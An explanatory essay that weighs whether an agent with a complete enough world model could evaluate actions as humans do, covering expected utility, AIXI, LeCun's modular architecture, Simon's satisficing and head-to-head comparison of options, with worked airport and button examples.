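# Can an artificial agent evaluate actions as humans do by simulating the world?

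## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence and in psychology, a world model is stored knowledge used to predict what follows from an action in a given state. For example, a person uses a world model to tell, before lifting a sofa, that it will stick in the stairwell. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that minds work with small-scale models of this kind. AI researchers have since turned his suggestion into a plan for building machines, in which an agent runs a model of the world forward to predict where each option leads, then takes the option with the best predicted outcome. According to Quanta Magazine, the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all believe that AI needs world models to be truly smart, scientific and safe.

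The plan is based on the claim that human-level intelligence needs an internal model of reality, and that an agent with a complete enough model could evaluate its possible actions as people evaluate theirs.

### Three claims in one

A bold version of the claim appears in *dreams of aixi*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power. It searches the programs that could have produced everything it has observed so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses them to predict the results of its actions. No computer can run AIXI in its pure form, but the post takes it as a guide to what intelligence is. It concludes that simulation is the core of intelligence and that human thought is "simply one approximate algorithm".

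That conclusion runs together three things which are easier to judge apart:

1. Necessity: an agent cannot reach human level without a world model.
2. Sufficiency: an agent with a complete enough world model, plus some way of scoring the outcomes it predicts, will choose well.
3. Likeness: when such an agent chooses, it does the same kind of thing that people do.

Chess shows that a model of the world can be necessary for evaluating actions without being sufficient. The rules are a complete model of the game because they determine the position that follows from any move, and the only outcomes to score are a win, a draw or a loss. The decision-theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Ernst Zermelo's 1913 proof that either White has a strategy that wins whatever Black does, or Black has one, or each side can force a draw. Two ideal players would therefore agree a draw,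 or one would resign, before the first move. Real players know the same rules and want the same result, but they have to play the game out, often badly, because they lack the computation to work out the best move from the rules. They still need some grasp of what the moves do in order to play.

Software agents also provide evidence, though it is weaker. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents with a world model to consult hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulations. A defender of sufficiency can reply that the agents would have done better with a better model or more practice at using one. That reply does not work for chess, where the model is already perfect.

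Simulating and scoring outcomes might be sufficient for choosing actions well without being necessary. A model-free agent picks its actions from learned values or habits, without simulating their outcomes. This may work very well for a commuter who has caught the same train for twenty years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could arise without such simulation, from loops of perception and action, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to test that view mathematically in *General agents contain world models*. They ask whether a model-free shortcut to human-level AI exists and, if not, how accurate and comprehensive the model has to be. The belief that no such shortcut exists is common enough that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reports it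 as background.

Likeness is the claim people most often take for granted. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) draws a parallel between machines that generate and compare possible futures and people who do so in their heads. Its example is someone who wonders whether to help a stranger in distress, pictures gratitude, exhaustion or no change, and acts on the expected reward. The parallel is plausible when there are only three futures to compare, but many decisions involve far more. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for several miles. The driver cannot work through every possible future and may consider only a few. A machine that worked through them all might choose better, which would support sufficiency but count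 against likeness. If it used the driver's shortcuts instead, it would be very like a person but would make the wrong choice about as often as the driver.

### States, actions and models

The formal vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. A state, written $s$, is a description of how things stand at a moment: a traveller is at home with a packed bag, two hours before a flight. An action, $a$, is something the agent can do in that state, such as get in the car. The transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state and the action:

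$$P(s' \mid s, a)$$

This function describes the world itself, and a world model is the agent's approximation of it. Richens and colleagues define a world model more precisely as any estimate $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$ that differs from the true probability by no more than some fixed error $\epsilon$. Their definition is narrower than everyday usage. A map of the railway station represents where things are, but it is not a world model in this sense because it does not predict what happens to someone who boards the 9.15.

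If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, an agent with a one-step model can predict any number of steps ahead by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. Running a model forward like this is internal simulation, and the number of steps before the agent scores the result is the planning depth. An agent can have the model without running the simulation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhihui Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is an informative representation of a system, from a simulation, which is an experiment conducted with the model.

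Zhu adds two complications. The first is that agents rarely see the whole state. The traveller sees the departure board but not the broken signal ten miles up the line, so any simulation has to start from a guess about the current state, expressed as probabilities over the states that fit what the traveller has seen. The second is that researchers use "world model" in different senses. Some mean a video generator and some mean a learned simulator, and Zhu notes that one can even view a policy (the rule that takes an agent from what it has observed to what it does) as implicitly containing a model. In that last sense, almost any competent agent has a world model, which makes the necessity claim much easier to defend but much less interesting as a guide to choosing actions.

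### Scores and expected utility

A world model by itself recommends nothing. It can predict that the traveller will miss the flight, but whether that matters is another question, and the answer has to come from a scoring function, which assigns a value to a predicted outcome, a state or an action. Decision theorists call the value of an outcome its utility, and they combine utilities with probabilities in the way that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out:

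$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility. The sum is the act's expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the traveller values catching the flight at 100 and missing it at 0. Driving to the airport subtracts 10 from either value and gets the traveller there in time with probability 0.8. Taking the train subtracts 20 and gets the traveller there in time with probability 0.95.

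| Option | Catches the flight | Misses the flight | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | probability 0.8, utility 90 | probability 0.2, utility −10 | 72 − 2 = 70 |
| Train | probability 0.95, utility 80 | probability 0.05, utility −20 | 76 − 1 = 75 |

The traveller should take the train. The probabilities in the table come from the world model and the utilities from the scoring function, and a change in either can reverse the advice. If the train's chance of arriving in time fell below 0.9, driving would score higher. If the flight were worth only 60, driving would score 38 and the train 37, even with the same probabilities.

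In the second reversal, with the flight at 60, the traveller still ranks the four outcomes in the same order as before: drive and catch it, take the train and catch it, drive and miss it, take the train and miss it. Only the distances between them have shrunk, so a scoring function has to do more than put outcomes in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the decision whether to carry an umbrella, in which two sets of utilities with the same ranking give opposite advice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the advice, but most other changes can.

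The encyclopedia treats expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, and grants that it often predicts their actual decisions badly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that the principle specifies which act to choose, but not how to arrive at that choice. A traveller who takes the train because a friend always does still satisfies the principle if the train has the highest expected utility. This matters when comparing artificial agents with humans, because two agents can make all the same choices and reach them in entirely different ways.

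### Why no agent can score everything

The airport decision has two options and one step. An agent with 10 options at each of 10 steps faces $10^{10}$, or 10 billion, sequences of actions. A fast computer could score them all, though a person could not. But each further step multiplies the total by ten, so a machine that scored a trillion sequences every second would need about three years for 20 steps and about 32 billion years for 30, more than twice the age of the universe.

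If chance gives each action just two possible outcomes, each step has 20 branches instead of 10, and the ten-step tree grows from 10 billion paths to about 10 trillion.

In a small world, an agent can avoid this problem when many paths lead to the same few states. It can work backwards from the last step, score each state once, and reuse the score wherever that state turns up. With 100 possible states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this takes about a million small calculations, even though there are $100^{10}$ possible histories of ten states, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts them. But realistic problems have far more than 100 states. The textbook gives the example of a robot whose whole picture of the world consists of 50 independent yes-or-no facts. It rightly calls that number absurdly small, yet 50 such facts already yield $2^{50}$ combinations, over a thousand trillion.

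So every agent that has to act in the real world leaves most of the tree unscored and needs a way to decide which part to look at. It might take the first option that meets a set standard, which is called satisficing. Or its designers might look for the program that does best on average among all those its hardware can run, which is called bounded optimality. Gershman and colleagues point out that the driver in the traffic jam, in deciding about the exit, also has to decide how long to think, how far ahead to plan, and even what to think about.

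### What "complete" could mean

The sufficiency claim depends heavily on what "complete enough" means, and a model can be complete in at least three ways. It can cover many parts of the world, represent them in fine detail, or be accurate, meaning that the probabilities it gives are close to the true ones. People who call for more complete models do not always say which they want.

Few definitions require a world model to have unlimited scope. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes one that requires only representations of some entities "within some slice of the world", and Zhu also holds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. The traveller's model is very narrow, containing only one road, one railway line and one flight.

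It is also very coarse. It represents no cars or passengers, only two probabilities, which are enough to make the choice. A simulator could render the drive to the airport in perfect video but put the train's chance of arriving in time at 0.85. The train would then score 65 and the traveller would drive. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Zhikang Chen and Tingting Zhu, 2026) argues that current models have this kind of problem. They predict pixels very well but still frequently break physical constraints and fail when someone intervenes in the scene. The paper concludes that visual realism is an unreliable sign that a model has the dynamics right.

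Models can also be accurate in different ways. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes models whose predicted states are consistent, models that correctly predict the effect of an intervention, and models whose predictions help an agent decide. A model can make consistent predictions and still be wrong about interventions. Suppose that 95 per cent of people who take the train catch their flights, but mainly because cautious people take trains and also leave early. A model that had learned this pattern would be right about train passengers in general, but it would overestimate our traveller's chance of catching the flight by taking the train tomorrow, because our traveller always leaves late. The traveller needs that second prediction to choose whether to take the train.

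In the airport decision, any model that gets both probabilities right to within less than 0.025 is accurate enough to choose the train, however little else it contains. This seems to support the sufficiency claim, since the decision doesn't require a complete model of the world. But the calculation assumes that someone has already identified the two probabilities that matter. If there is a rail strike tomorrow and the model has no place for strikes, more precision about ordinary days will not help the traveller, and nothing inside the model will show that strikes are missing.

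## The case for choosing by simulating and scoring

An engineer can design a bridge that will carry a train without first building several bridges and driving trains over them. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, took this ability as a clue to how thought works. The engineer represents the bridge with symbols, such as numbers for lengths and loads, calculates new numbers from them, and uses the results to build it.

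Lord Kelvin's tide predictor already did something similar. It used pulleys on levers to combine several regular oscillations into one that rose and fell as the tide would at a given place. Craik counted it as a model, though it looked nothing like the sea, because it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects that mattered. He suggested that patterns of activity in the nervous system could model events in the same sense. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could then try out alternatives in its head, conclude which was best, and react to situations before they arose.

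Craik's account already contains most of the simulation view, but it lacks a scoring function. He doesn't explain how the organism concludes that one alternative is better than another.

He also claimed less than many of the people who cite him. He allowed that minds might also work in other ways, and he called the evidence from anatomy scanty. He did not expect the model to be complete, since any model differs from the thing it imitates and must break down somewhere. A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. For example, shipbuilders tested the design of the liner Queen Mary on a small model in a tank.

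### AIXI step by step

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the simulation view its most exact form in AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$. The environment then returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Below, $x_t$ stands for the observation and reward of cycle $t$ together. AIXI lives for $m$ cycles, so $a_{1:m}$ is a lifetime of actions and $x_{1:m}$ is everything that the environment sends back. The first formula gives each such lifetime a weight $w$, and the second uses the weights to pick an action:

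$$w(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m}r_t\Big)\,w(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$$

The calculation has four parts.

1. The first formula weighs programs. $U$ is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that might be generating what the agent sees. The sum takes one possible history, made up of everything the agent has seen so far plus one imagined future, and collects every program that would output exactly that history in response to the agent's actions. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits counts for $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. A program that has already got something wrong drops out.
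2. In the second formula, the large bracket adds up the rewards in that imagined future.
3. The $\sum$ signs in front of the bracket average over what the environment might send back, using the weights, and the $\max$ signs pick the best action at each point. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it has to choose the next.
4. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action for the present cycle that leads to the highest average. The agent takes it, sees what happens, and does the whole calculation again.

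The weighted programs are AIXI's world model and the rewards are its scores. Its planning depth is the rest of its life.

For example, suppose only two programs still fit everything the agent has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can press a left button or a right button. Both programs predict that the left button gives a reward of 1 every time. The shorter program predicts that the right button gives no reward, and the longer one predicts that it gives a reward of 3 every time.

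With one cycle left, the left button is worth 1 and the right button is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses left. With three cycles left, pressing left every time earns 3. If AIXI presses right first, it has a 0.8 chance of getting nothing, switching to the left button and ending with 2, and a 0.2 chance of getting 3, continuing to press right and ending with 9. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, so AIXI presses right. An agent that had to choose all three presses in advance could average at most 3.

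Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, that AIXI needs no separate bonus for novelty, because it explores whenever what it might learn is worth more than what it gives up. AIXI's model is also incomplete, in the sense that AIXI considers every computable environment but doesn't know which one it is in. The formula still specifies how to act well despite that uncertainty.

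Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, claimed that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Genewein and colleagues interpret this precisely to mean that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI can still earn less than another agent in a particular environment. If the shorter program in the example is the true one, AIXI ends with a reward of 2, while an agent that always pressed left would end with 3.

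This result is the best formal support for the sufficiency claim. If something supplies the rewards, an agent can choose as well as possible on average just by simulating and scoring, although no computer could run the calculation. The result does not support the necessity claim. Hutter's formula fixes a finite set of actions and observations and a finite lifetime, so in principle someone could write out a gigantic table of AIXI's action for every possible history. An agent that looked up its actions in this table would earn exactly the same rewards without simulating anything.

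### What *Dreams of AIXI* infers

The 2010 essay *dreams of aixi* uses this theory to argue that simulation is the core of intelligence. If the best possible agent works by running programs that reproduce its world, the essay argues, any sufficiently powerful mind will run simulations too, whatever its goals. It predicts that as the mind's computing power grows, these simulations will approach the fidelity of real universes, including conscious inhabitants. It describes a scenario in which the first advanced civilisation in a galaxy simulates the future of life on other planets, rates the outcomes by some ethical theory, and intervenes to improve them. It concludes that if technological progress continues, we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

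The inference from AIXI to intelligence in general is weak. A perfect chess player could search the game to its end, but this doesn't show that a good player searches at all. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) more modestly presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for an engine.

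The prediction about fidelity has a different problem. AIXI gives up nothing by adding detail, because its computing power is unlimited. Any real agent has to use limited computing power for detail, and it benefits only if the detail might change what it does. An agent with a thousand times more computing power could run more detailed simulations, but it could also consider more options, look further ahead or think about more decisions. In Craik's account, models are useful because they are cheaper and more convenient than what they represent, and a simulation as detailed as a universe would lose those advantages.

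The essay, like Craik, does not specify the scoring function, and says there is no need to speculate about the criteria by which the civilisation would rate its simulated futures. But two civilisations with identical simulations could do opposite things to the same planet if their criteria differed.

### LeCun's architecture

AIXI is a definition of ideal choice. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, written while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes something that engineers could try to build. The agent has separate modules for predicting, scoring and searching, and they work together roughly as follows when a car approaches a bend:

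1. A perception module estimates the present state: the car's speed, the curve of the road, the snow on it.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, such as holding the speed and turning the wheel.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow. It can predict several, because the road may or may not be icy.
4. A cost module gives the predicted states a single number for how bad they are for the agent, which LeCun calls discomfort or energy. A skid scores high.
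5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the cost, perhaps by braking earlier, and the world model and cost module assess the new version.
6. When the actor has found a sequence with a low cost, the agent carries out the first action or first few actions. It can then look at the road again and repeat the process.

A short-term memory stores the predicted states and their costs, and a module called the configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

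The cost has two parts. The first is an intrinsic cost, covering things like pain and hunger, that designers build in and learning can't change. The second comes from a critic, a module that learns from experience to estimate future intrinsic cost. AIXI adds up rewards to the end of its life, but LeCun's driver can simulate a few seconds ahead and use the critic to estimate the rest. Its choices therefore depend partly on learned values and not only on simulation.

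The actor's search also takes much less computation than AIXI's. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the final cost. The actor can then improve a plan in small steps without scoring every alternative. However, it may settle on a plan that has a lower cost than similar plans but not the lowest cost overall.

For longer tasks, LeCun proposes simulating at several levels of detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses the example of a cook making crêpes. One can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, and fry the batter, but can predict the cook's hand movements accurately only a short time ahead. So the agent plans the broad steps first and treats each as a goal for the more detailed level below. Meta AI also acknowledged that much was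 missing from the proposal, including how to train the critic and build the configurator.

LeCun suggests that people and animals have a single world-model engine, probably in the prefrontal cortex, which they reconfigure for each situation. If this hypothesis is right, it would support the claim that an agent built this way evaluates actions as humans do. However, his design doesn't require the agent to simulate all the time. It has two modes, which VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun’s vision for creating autonomous machines* traces to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In the fast mode, the agent goes straight from perception to action, and LeCun (2022) lists the world model as optional in his slides for an April talk that year.

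### How supporters put it now

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build agents of this kind. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he raised $1.03 billion for it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word of a text. In the same article, LeCun says that they are useful for writing code but will not lead to human-level intelligence. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he made the same case at the RAISE conference in July 2026.

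These public statements mostly claim that world models are necessary. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, quotes LeCun as saying he cannot imagine a real agent that is unable to foresee the consequences of its actions. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum goes further and describes intelligence itself as building a model of the world in the brain and using it to simulate outcomes and avoid serious mistakes. At the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, a speaker from AMI called world models indispensable for moving AI into the real world, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

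Even if they are right that an agent needs a world model, a language model might learn one from text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge network to predict internet text may be a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, and that following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning. They call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive. Still, two of the most prominent versions of the simulation view both hold that an agent should predict and plan, and differ on whether it can learn to predict well enough from text.

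Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has a more basic doubt. She told 蒋's readers that researchers don't yet know what a world model should represent, or whether representing physical reality internally would produce general intelligence. The case for choosing by simulating and scoring therefore has to rest on what a world model lets an agent do that it couldn't do as easily, or at all, without one.

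### New goals without relearning

A commuter who has learned to turn left at the church and right at the bank has to learn a new route when the office moves, but a taxi driver who knows the streets can go to an address that no passenger has asked for before. There are 9,900 possible journeys between 100 places, counting each direction separately, and one map of a few hundred streets is enough to work them all out.

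An agent with a world model keeps its predictions about what will happen separate from its goals. In Zhu's notation, the transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$ depends on the environment $e$ but not on the task $g$, while the reward function $r_g(s_t, a_t)$ depends on the task. When the task changes, the agent can keep its predictions and replace its scores. A model-free agent combines the two in its learned values. If it has learned that turning left is good, it has no record of whether that was because of where the road goes or because of its goal at the time.

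LeCun's configurator is meant to take advantage of this separation. In VentureBeat's example, an agent that needs to drive in a nail without a hammer looks for something heavy and solid, plans how to pick it up and swing it, and scores whether it is easy to wield and close enough. The agent uses what it already knows about weight and hardness for a new purpose.

This is an argument that the separation is necessary, and it gets stronger as the range of goals widens, because an agent meant to do whatever people ask can't learn a new set of habits for every request. An agent with one fixed goal has little to gain from the separation.

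However, a policy can take the goal as an input, as in Zhu's definition, and an agent trained on thousands of goals might respond well to a new one without explicitly simulating anything. Richens and colleagues try to settle with a theorem whether such an agent must have learned a world model. Without such a result, the argument shows only that a model is an efficient way to pursue many goals.

The taxi driver's map can leave out the trees, the shops and the colour of the front doors. But if a passenger in a wheelchair asks for a route without steps, a map that doesn't show them won't help. For this argument to work, the model has to cover whatever the new goals depend on, which may be a small part of the world.

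### Learning from mistakes without making them

Some mistakes are too harmful to learn from by making them. Craik thought that one function of thinking in animals is to represent danger before it comes, so that they can avoid it without "repeated bitter experience". LeCun makes the same point about driving. A car that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to find out that taking a bend too fast makes it skid. A teenager who has never driven can predict the skid from a general understanding of how things move, and learns to drive in about 20 hours.

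A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours already has many years of experience of running, cycling and falling over. LeCun would say that this experience supplied the world model, which is plausible, but it could also have supplied a simple fear of going round corners fast. The comparison therefore shows that earlier learning carries over to driving, but not that the teenager uses it by simulating a skid.

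Still, there is a good argument that a world model is sometimes necessary. An agent that learns only from its own trials can't learn to avoid something that will destroy it the first time. It needs another source of caution, which could be a world model, inheritance or instruction. LeCun's own design relies partly on built-in caution, since the intrinsic cost can be high near fire or extreme heat. A child can keep away from a live rail because an adult has warned them about it. But built-in caution and instruction only cover known dangers, so a world model is hard to replace when the danger is new to everyone and the first mistake would be fatal.

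Even then, a rough model may be enough. The teenager has to foresee that the car will leave the road, but not where each wheel will end up. Meta AI makes the same point about ordinary driving, where it helps to anticipate what other cars will do, but there is no need to predict the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

Choosing actions with an incomplete model can make an agent falsely confident. A driver who has never heard of black ice sees a wet road, imagines a safe turn and takes the bend with more confidence than someone who had not thought about the turn. So the model can be very sparse, but it must include the mistakes that would be fatal.

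### Answering "what if"

To choose between three options, an agent has to compare three futures, at least two of which will never happen. It therefore has to predict what each action would lead to, including actions it has never tried. A model lets it evaluate an untried action by combining things it already knows, instead of having to guess the action's value from its resemblance to actions it has tried. Craik's engineer, for example, can use the strength of steel and the weight of a train to predict whether a bridge will hold before it is built.

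This argument supports the claim that simulating and scoring are sufficient for choosing well. If a model correctly predicts the outcome of every option on the list, and the agent scores those outcomes correctly, the agent only has to pick the option with the highest score. But someone has to draw up the list, and the engineer can't learn from calculations that a ferry would have been better if nobody thought of one. The argument gives little support to the claim that they are necessary, since an agent that guesses from resemblance to past cases will usually choose well if its guesses are usually right.

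"What if" questions can also be about the past, and these require more of a model. Suppose a traveller takes the train to the airport, misses the flight, and wonders whether driving would have been better. A driver normally gets there in time with probability 0.8, so driving seems to have been the better choice. Then the traveller hears that an accident had closed the road all morning, so driving would have failed too.

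To get this right, the traveller has to change only the choice of transport and hold fixed the accident that happened. The usual probability of arriving in time is not enough, because it averages over mornings with and without accidents. The model has to represent the accident as a cause of delay, and as something that would have happened whichever way the traveller went. Otherwise, the traveller might decide to drive next time for a bad reason. Ingmar Posner, who leads an AI laboratory at Oxford, believes for similar reasons that robots will need models that capture cause and effect, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*.

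The model can be very small, since the traveller only needs to know about one road on one morning. AMI's researchers are deliberately designing incomplete models. tportal describes a system that forms abstractions of the world, uses them to estimate the outcomes of actions, and filters out useless information. The hard part is telling in advance which information is useless. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold can ignore the colour of the train crossing it but has to account for the wind.

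## The objection that people evaluate only a few outcomes

A traveller choosing between the car and the train ignores almost everything that could happen on the way, and other people do the same when they make decisions. This is the starting point of the main objection to the claim that an agent with a complete enough model could evaluate actions as people do:

1. People choose well enough to set the standard for human-level intelligence.
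2. When they choose, they evaluate only a few outcomes of a few options.
3. Therefore, an agent can choose at a human level without evaluating every outcome of every option.

We need experiments to find out how few outcomes people evaluate, but there are clearly far too many for anyone to evaluate them all. The first premise doesn't require people to choose perfectly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical offer of £100 to anyone who can give the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people know, but very few would win the money, so an agent could fail this test and still be as intelligent as a person.

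### Defending artificial agents and attacking the simulation view

People use the objection for two purposes. One is to answer a critic who says that a robot will never reach human level because its model leaves out most of the world. The robot's designer can reply that people can't score every outcome either, which shows that an incomplete model doesn't by itself keep an agent below human level.

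However, it doesn't show that this robot's model is good enough. One agent might consider catching or missing the flight by car or by train, while another considers getting a window or an aisle seat with each means of transport. Both have evaluated four outcomes, but only the first is likely to choose well. The designer still has to show that the robot leaves out only what matters little to the choice.

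The objection can also be used against the simulation view. If people choose well after evaluating only a few outcomes, then evaluating every outcome can't be what makes their choices good. This undermines the claim that any agent that tries to score every outcome is evaluating actions as humans do. Something else must also explain why one person chooses better than another when both have considered only two or three possibilities.

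But this objection leaves much of the simulation view intact. Someone who imagines two futures and picks the better one is still simulating and scoring outcomes, and may be using a very detailed model to do so. A taxi driver may compare only two routes but know thousands of streets, and may need to know the other streets to see that these two routes are worth comparing. The objection also doesn't count against the sufficiency claim.

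A designer who defends the robot by saying that people manage with incomplete models can't also promise that a more complete model will, by itself, bring the robot closer to human level.

### Simon's satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon worked out how an agent might choose without scoring everything in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists at the time usually assumed a person who knew every option and its possible outcomes, and could say how good each outcome was. Simon wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have. He simplified the task in three main ways:

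1. The person considers only some of the available options.
2. The person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, without giving each its own utility. For example, someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000.
3. The person examines the options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

Simon called the standard an aspiration level. In his account, it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A year later, he began calling this kind of choice satisficing.

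In the airport example, a traveller following the strict version of Simon's rule rejects both options if missing the flight is unsatisfactory, because either the car or the train might arrive too late. The traveller would have to lower the standard or think of another option. A looser version applies the standard to an option's expected utility. Suppose the traveller considers driving first and will accept any score above 65. Driving scores 70, so the traveller drives without scoring the train, which would have scored 5 points higher, at 75.

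If the traveller had thought of the train first, the same standard would have led to the better choice. A standard of 72 would have done so in either order, and a standard of 80 would have ruled out both options. So a satisficer's success depends on the standard and the order in which options come to mind, and the satisficing rule doesn't specify either. The traveller may still have been right to stop, because scoring the train might have taken more effort than a gain of 5 was worth.

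Simon's model supports the designer's defence because it gives an exact procedure for choosing with little information. It is less useful as an objection to simulation, since the satisficing traveller still predicts what will happen on the drive and scores the result, then stops after one option.

### Comparing options without scoring each one

The traveller can also save work by looking only at how the options differ. The train's probability of arriving in time is 0.15 higher than the car's, and catching the flight is worth 100, so the train's extra reliability is worth 15. The train costs 10 more, so it is better by 5. The full calculation gave the same result, but this method doesn't require working out a score for either option.

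The traveller can also stop before knowing exactly how much more reliable the train is. The train is worth its extra cost if its advantage in reliability is more than 0.1, so someone who is sure the advantage is at least 0.12 can buy a ticket without finding out whether it is 0.15 or 0.2.

Comparing options directly can also be more accurate. *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have to choose between two projects that do good by cutting carbon emissions. Alice estimates how many tonnes the first project will save and multiplies this by her estimate of the good that saving a tonne does. Bob does the same for the second. Suppose they correctly estimate that the first will save 110 tonnes and the second 100. If Alice values a tonne at 8 and Bob at 12, the first project scores 880 and the second 1,200, so they pick the worse one. They would have chosen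 correctly if they had compared only the tonnes.

One person working alone can make the same mistake, because people often give different answers when they estimate the same thing twice. A reader's comment on the essay cites a 2008 experiment in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that averaging one person's two answers to a question, given weeks apart, improved accuracy about a third as much as averaging two people's answers. If one person's answers vary this much, scoring options separately can introduce differences that come from the scoring rather than the options.

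An ideal reasoner would notice that Alice and Bob were estimating the same value and correct for it. The essay replies that the connections between real estimates are usually much harder to spot. The calculations for a health project and an education project may share no steps, even though both depend on the same uncertain facts about a society. The essay therefore concludes only that separate scoring is not always best, which seems right.

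Comparing options side by side also makes it easier to treat them equally. A traveller who spends five minutes imagining what could go wrong with the train and one minute on the car will probably find more problems with the train, even if the car has just as many.

But ignoring everything the options have in common can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the airline will cancel the flight, whichever way the traveller gets to the airport. This reduces the average value of arriving in time from 100 to 60, and at that value driving is the better choice. A shared cost, such as an airport fee, cancels out of the comparison, but a shared risk may not, because it can change how much the differences between the options are worth.

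Differences between options are also harder to reuse than scores. If a traveller has scored the train at 75 and a friend then offers a lift that scores 73, the traveller can immediately see that the train is better. A traveller who knows only that the train beats driving by 5 has to make another comparison to choose between the train and the lift.

A supporter of simulation can reply that full scoring takes less computation than it seems to, because an agent only has to predict its own future perceptions, not the whole world's future. AIXI, for instance, predicts only its observations and rewards. But the traveller's perceptions at the gate will depend on the traffic, a signal ten miles up the line and the airline's staff. So although the agent has fewer things to predict, predicting even one of them accurately can require simulating much of the world or relying on a rough summary such as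 "the train is usually on time". The reply also assumes that the agent cares only about what it will perceive, while a parent might want a child to be safe even if the parent will never find out.

### A test of a choice or a way of making it

One objection is that nobody could calculate the expected utility of everything. The standard answer is that the theory only tests the choice a person ends up making. Someone walking to a shop to buy soap could at any moment turn round, start running, check their shoelaces or hum the national anthem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that evaluating all these possibilities at every step would be hopeless, and that the theory doesn't require it.

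According to the theory, it can even be better not to calculate. The textbook gives the example of an agent that can turn left, turn right, or calculate which is better and then do that. In the airport example, taking the train scores 75. If the time and effort of calculating lower the score by 1, then calculating first and taking the train scores 74, so the traveller would do better just to take the train.

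This argument works because the theory describes an ideal agent that is already certain of everything its evidence implies, so it learns nothing new from the calculation. A real traveller doesn't already know the answer, so calculating might be worth the effort. Still, the example shows that the theory gives no reason to calculate for its own sake.

This answer leaves open how people who don't calculate could choose the best option except by luck. The textbook raises this question and suggests that they often use shortcuts that tend to give the same result as calculating. For example, most people brush their teeth out of habit, and someone who has already decided to go to the shop can follow that plan without reconsidering it at every corner. A musician who tried to calculate the value of each possible next note would probably ruin the performance.

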